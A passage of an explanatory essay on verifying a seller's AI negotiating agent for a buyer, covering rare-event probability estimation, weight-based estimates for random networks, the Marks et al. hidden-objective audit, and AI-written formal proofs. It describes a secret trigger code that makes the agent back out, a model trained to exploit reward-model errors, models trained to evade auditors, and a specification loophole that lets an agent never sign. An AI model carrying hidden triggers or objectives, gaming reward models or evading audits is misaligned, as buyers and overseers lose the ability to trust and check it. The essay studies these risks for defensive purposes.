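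Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton are still interested in the other approach because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behavior. Their example is a network that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with 256-bit outputs. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability, $2^{-256}$.

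The same example shows why a buyer can't rely on a low probability. Suppose the seller backs out whenever a contract contains a secret 256-bit code. On random contracts, this happens with probability about $2^{-256}$, so an estimate of that size would be correct. But the seller's owner knows the code and can use it to make the seller back out at any time. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution that gives every possible input some probability, and defining the bad behavior so strictly that it can't happen by accident. Even then, the estimate would have to distinguish a probability of $2^{-256}$ from zero.

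### Estimates from the weights alone

Wu and Hilton's methods still run the model on samples. In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposed doing without them. Its *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that some method can estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as well as sampling can, in the same computing time. If the time allows $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, the estimate $G$ should satisfy, on average over a set of similar questions,

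$$(G - \mathbb{E}[M(x)])^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}[M(x)].$$

Using structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. It would take around $10^{18}$ runs to see all three at once, but about three million runs are enough to estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results.

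In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) used the weights of randomly initialized feedforward networks to estimate their average output. For example, a ReLU unit might have input $z = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables. Then $z$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the unit's average output is exactly $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.995. Sampling would need about 85,000 runs to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.01.

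After the first layer, the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly. The method therefore passes forward *cumulants*, numbers that summarize a distribution. The simplest are the averages and covariances, which measure how pairs of values vary together. Higher cumulants measure departures from the bell curve. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

On networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent, while sampling would almost always have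 given an estimate of zero.

These results cover random networks, which haven't learned anything, so they don't yet help a buyer dealing with a seller that is a trained network. Training selects weights for their combined effect, so the assumption that the remaining errors behave randomly may fail. Wu and colleagues expect that analyzing trained networks, or networks chosen by an adversary, will require information about how the weights were chosen. ARC imagines an algorithm that builds an explanation of the network step by step as it trains. The explanation could be as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable to people.

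A buyer who receives only the finished weights would therefore depend on the seller for the explanation. ARC doesn't require the explanation to be checkable, which is reasonable when a developer examines its own model. But in a negotiation, a dishonest seller could supply a false explanation that makes a dangerous behavior look extremely rare.

### Looking for a planted objective

Investigators can also use weights to find out where to look. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, using a language model they had given a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with *reward models*, networks that score replies. Marks and colleagues taught their model about errors that reward models supposedly make and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, which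 suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams then looked for concerning behavior and its cause without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, trying unusual prompts, and using *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

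This is encouraging for a buyer with the weights, but the three successful teams also had the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed. A seller might well share its weights and keep its data secret. The exercise also used only one model, so it couldn't measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model that has none. And a seller that expects an audit could train its model to evade the auditors' tools. If the auditors find nothing, how much the buyer learns depends on how likely they were to find a hidden objective if one existed.

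### What a stronger prover would change

These weaker results may all be temporary, because AI systems are becoming very good at writing proofs. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, September 2026) presents a complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days, largely on its own.

Proofs about software have advanced just as quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines and cover the compiled machine code. They show that test programs built from the libraries don't crash on any input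 of up to 64 megabytes. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) notes that a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so nobody has to trust Claude to write valid ones.

A stronger prover would remove some of the obstacles to checking a seller's weights. It could write the compact proofs that people now write by hand, and try thousands of explanations of a network to see which gives the best bound. It could search for the invariants and barrier functions that prove a policy safe over unlimited time. It might also find structure in errors that look random to people. These improvements could extend proofs to much larger networks than they can handle today.

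But some networks probably have good properties with no short proof for any prover to write down. Checking a property of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so if every true property of every such network had a reasonably short proof, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Ordinary trained networks may be easier, but the unexplained errors in the compact proofs are a reason to worry about them too, since a network may be accurate only because millions of small errors happen to cancel. A seller can also deliberately make its network hard to check.

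A prover also cannot prove a false property. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing of the libraries had missed. A programmer can usually fix a faulty line of code without breaking the rest of the program. But language models lack many of the properties a buyer would want, and retraining a model to remove one failure can introduce others.

Developers had also already written programs that feed each library random data to see whether it crashes, and the project automatically converted these tests into formal properties. A negotiating agent comes with no such tests. "Doesn't crash" means the same thing for almost any program, but nobody has defined "deals honestly" as precisely. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply to 239 particular entry points and to a model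 of the processor and operating system.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and modeling the system. The buyer doesn't need to read 180 million lines of proof, only the few lines that state what they prove. Suppose the seller's owner offers a proof that the seller "never backs out of a signed contract", and the formal definition counts a contract as signed only once both parties have signed. The seller can still agree to a price, let the buyer turn down other offers, and never sign.
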